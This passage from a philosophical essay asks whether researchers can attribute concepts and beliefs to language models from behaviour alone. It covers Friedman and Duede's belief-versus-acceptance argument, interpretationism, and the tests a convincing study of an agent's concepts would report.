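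Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify mental states by studying hidden states alone. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can affect what a model says, be fairly coherent and occur across many subjects, so it could meet most or all of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The difference appears only when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same in different contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see which one changes the model's behaviour.

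Friedman and Duede borrow another example from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They did not realise until they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while signals from prey affect a small area. They then tried small signals in the laboratory and found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

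This is a good argument for studying behaviour and hidden states together. Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that researchers can answer many practical questions about AI systems without deciding whether the systems have mental states. That may be true of questions about when a model's answers are unreliable. Their approach doesn't help someone who wants to know what concepts lie behind the answers, because it sets that question aside.

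### If concepts are whatever makes sense of behaviour

Interpretationists would object to searching an agent's hidden states for evidence of its concepts. On their view, an agent has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. By extension, an agent has a concept of a wolf if crediting it with one is part of the best way to make sense of what it does, and there is no further fact for a hidden state to confirm.

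Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong version of this position for language models. As Millière and Buckner explain, Cappelen and Dever start from the fact that people ordinarily describe models as answering questions. They think only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so we are justified in attributing these to models too, without looking inside them.

Interpretationism sensibly implies that all three versions of the animal network have the same concepts, because they do the same thing in every situation. The differences between their similarity maps don't matter. Interpretationism also explains why Smolin and Wilder could study models' beliefs without measuring any hidden states.

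But interpretationism has consequences that weaken the inference from words to concepts. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, a post about this research, Wilder points out that we can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. An interpreter has to assume some standard of rationality to exclude these. Observers with different standards could then attribute different concepts to the same agent, and an agent with very unfamiliar concepts might look irrational.

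Interpretationists must also accept that there is sometimes no fact about which concept a speaker has. If "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" make equally good sense of everything a speaker does, the speaker doesn't determinately have one concept or the other. Likewise, the machine that counts flips of a light switch modulo four would have no more concepts than the machine with two states, as long as nobody retrains or alters it. An interpretationist could count what an agent would do after retraining or an intervention as part of its behaviour. That would distinguish the two machines, but it would also make internal evidence relevant again.

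In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous database. A strict interpretationist has to say that the machine has the same concepts as a person who would say the same things. Most people find this hard to believe, but anyone who denies it because of how the machine works is assuming that having concepts depends partly on internal processes.

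Even if interpretationism is right, an observer can be wrong about an agent's concepts. The best interpretation is the one that fits everything the agent does or would do, and the observer has seen only part of that. Interpretationists therefore have as much reason as anyone else to test their conclusions on new behaviour.

### What a convincing study would report

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. By this standard, a convincing study of an agent's concepts would combine all four checks and report the following:

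- which relations among concepts the researchers meant to test, how they would measure them and which rival structures they considered, all decided before they saw the answers
- how well they predicted the agent's behaviour with new words and in new situations, compared with predictions based on word statistics or on other agents
- whether the hidden states agreed with the answers under several measures of similarity, and what happened with shuffled labels
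- what changed when they altered a hidden state, what stayed the same, and whether random changes of the same size had similar effects
- how often the same method gave the right answer for agents whose concepts the researchers already knew
- which rival structures they could not exclude.

The study by Schiekiera and colleagues meets several of these standards but includes no interventions on hidden states.

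Researchers could build the missing test of known concepts with agents like the one that says "gar". They might train 20 agents to use one word for both dogs and wolves, with ten learning to treat the two animals differently and ten learning to treat them alike. After confirming this difference by intervention, the researchers would give transcripts of the agents' speech to an observer who didn't know which agents were which. An observer who guessed would identify 18 or more correctly only about once in 5,000 attempts. If the observer did that well, and did it again with agents trained differently, researchers would have some reason to trust the same method with an agent whose concepts nobody knows.
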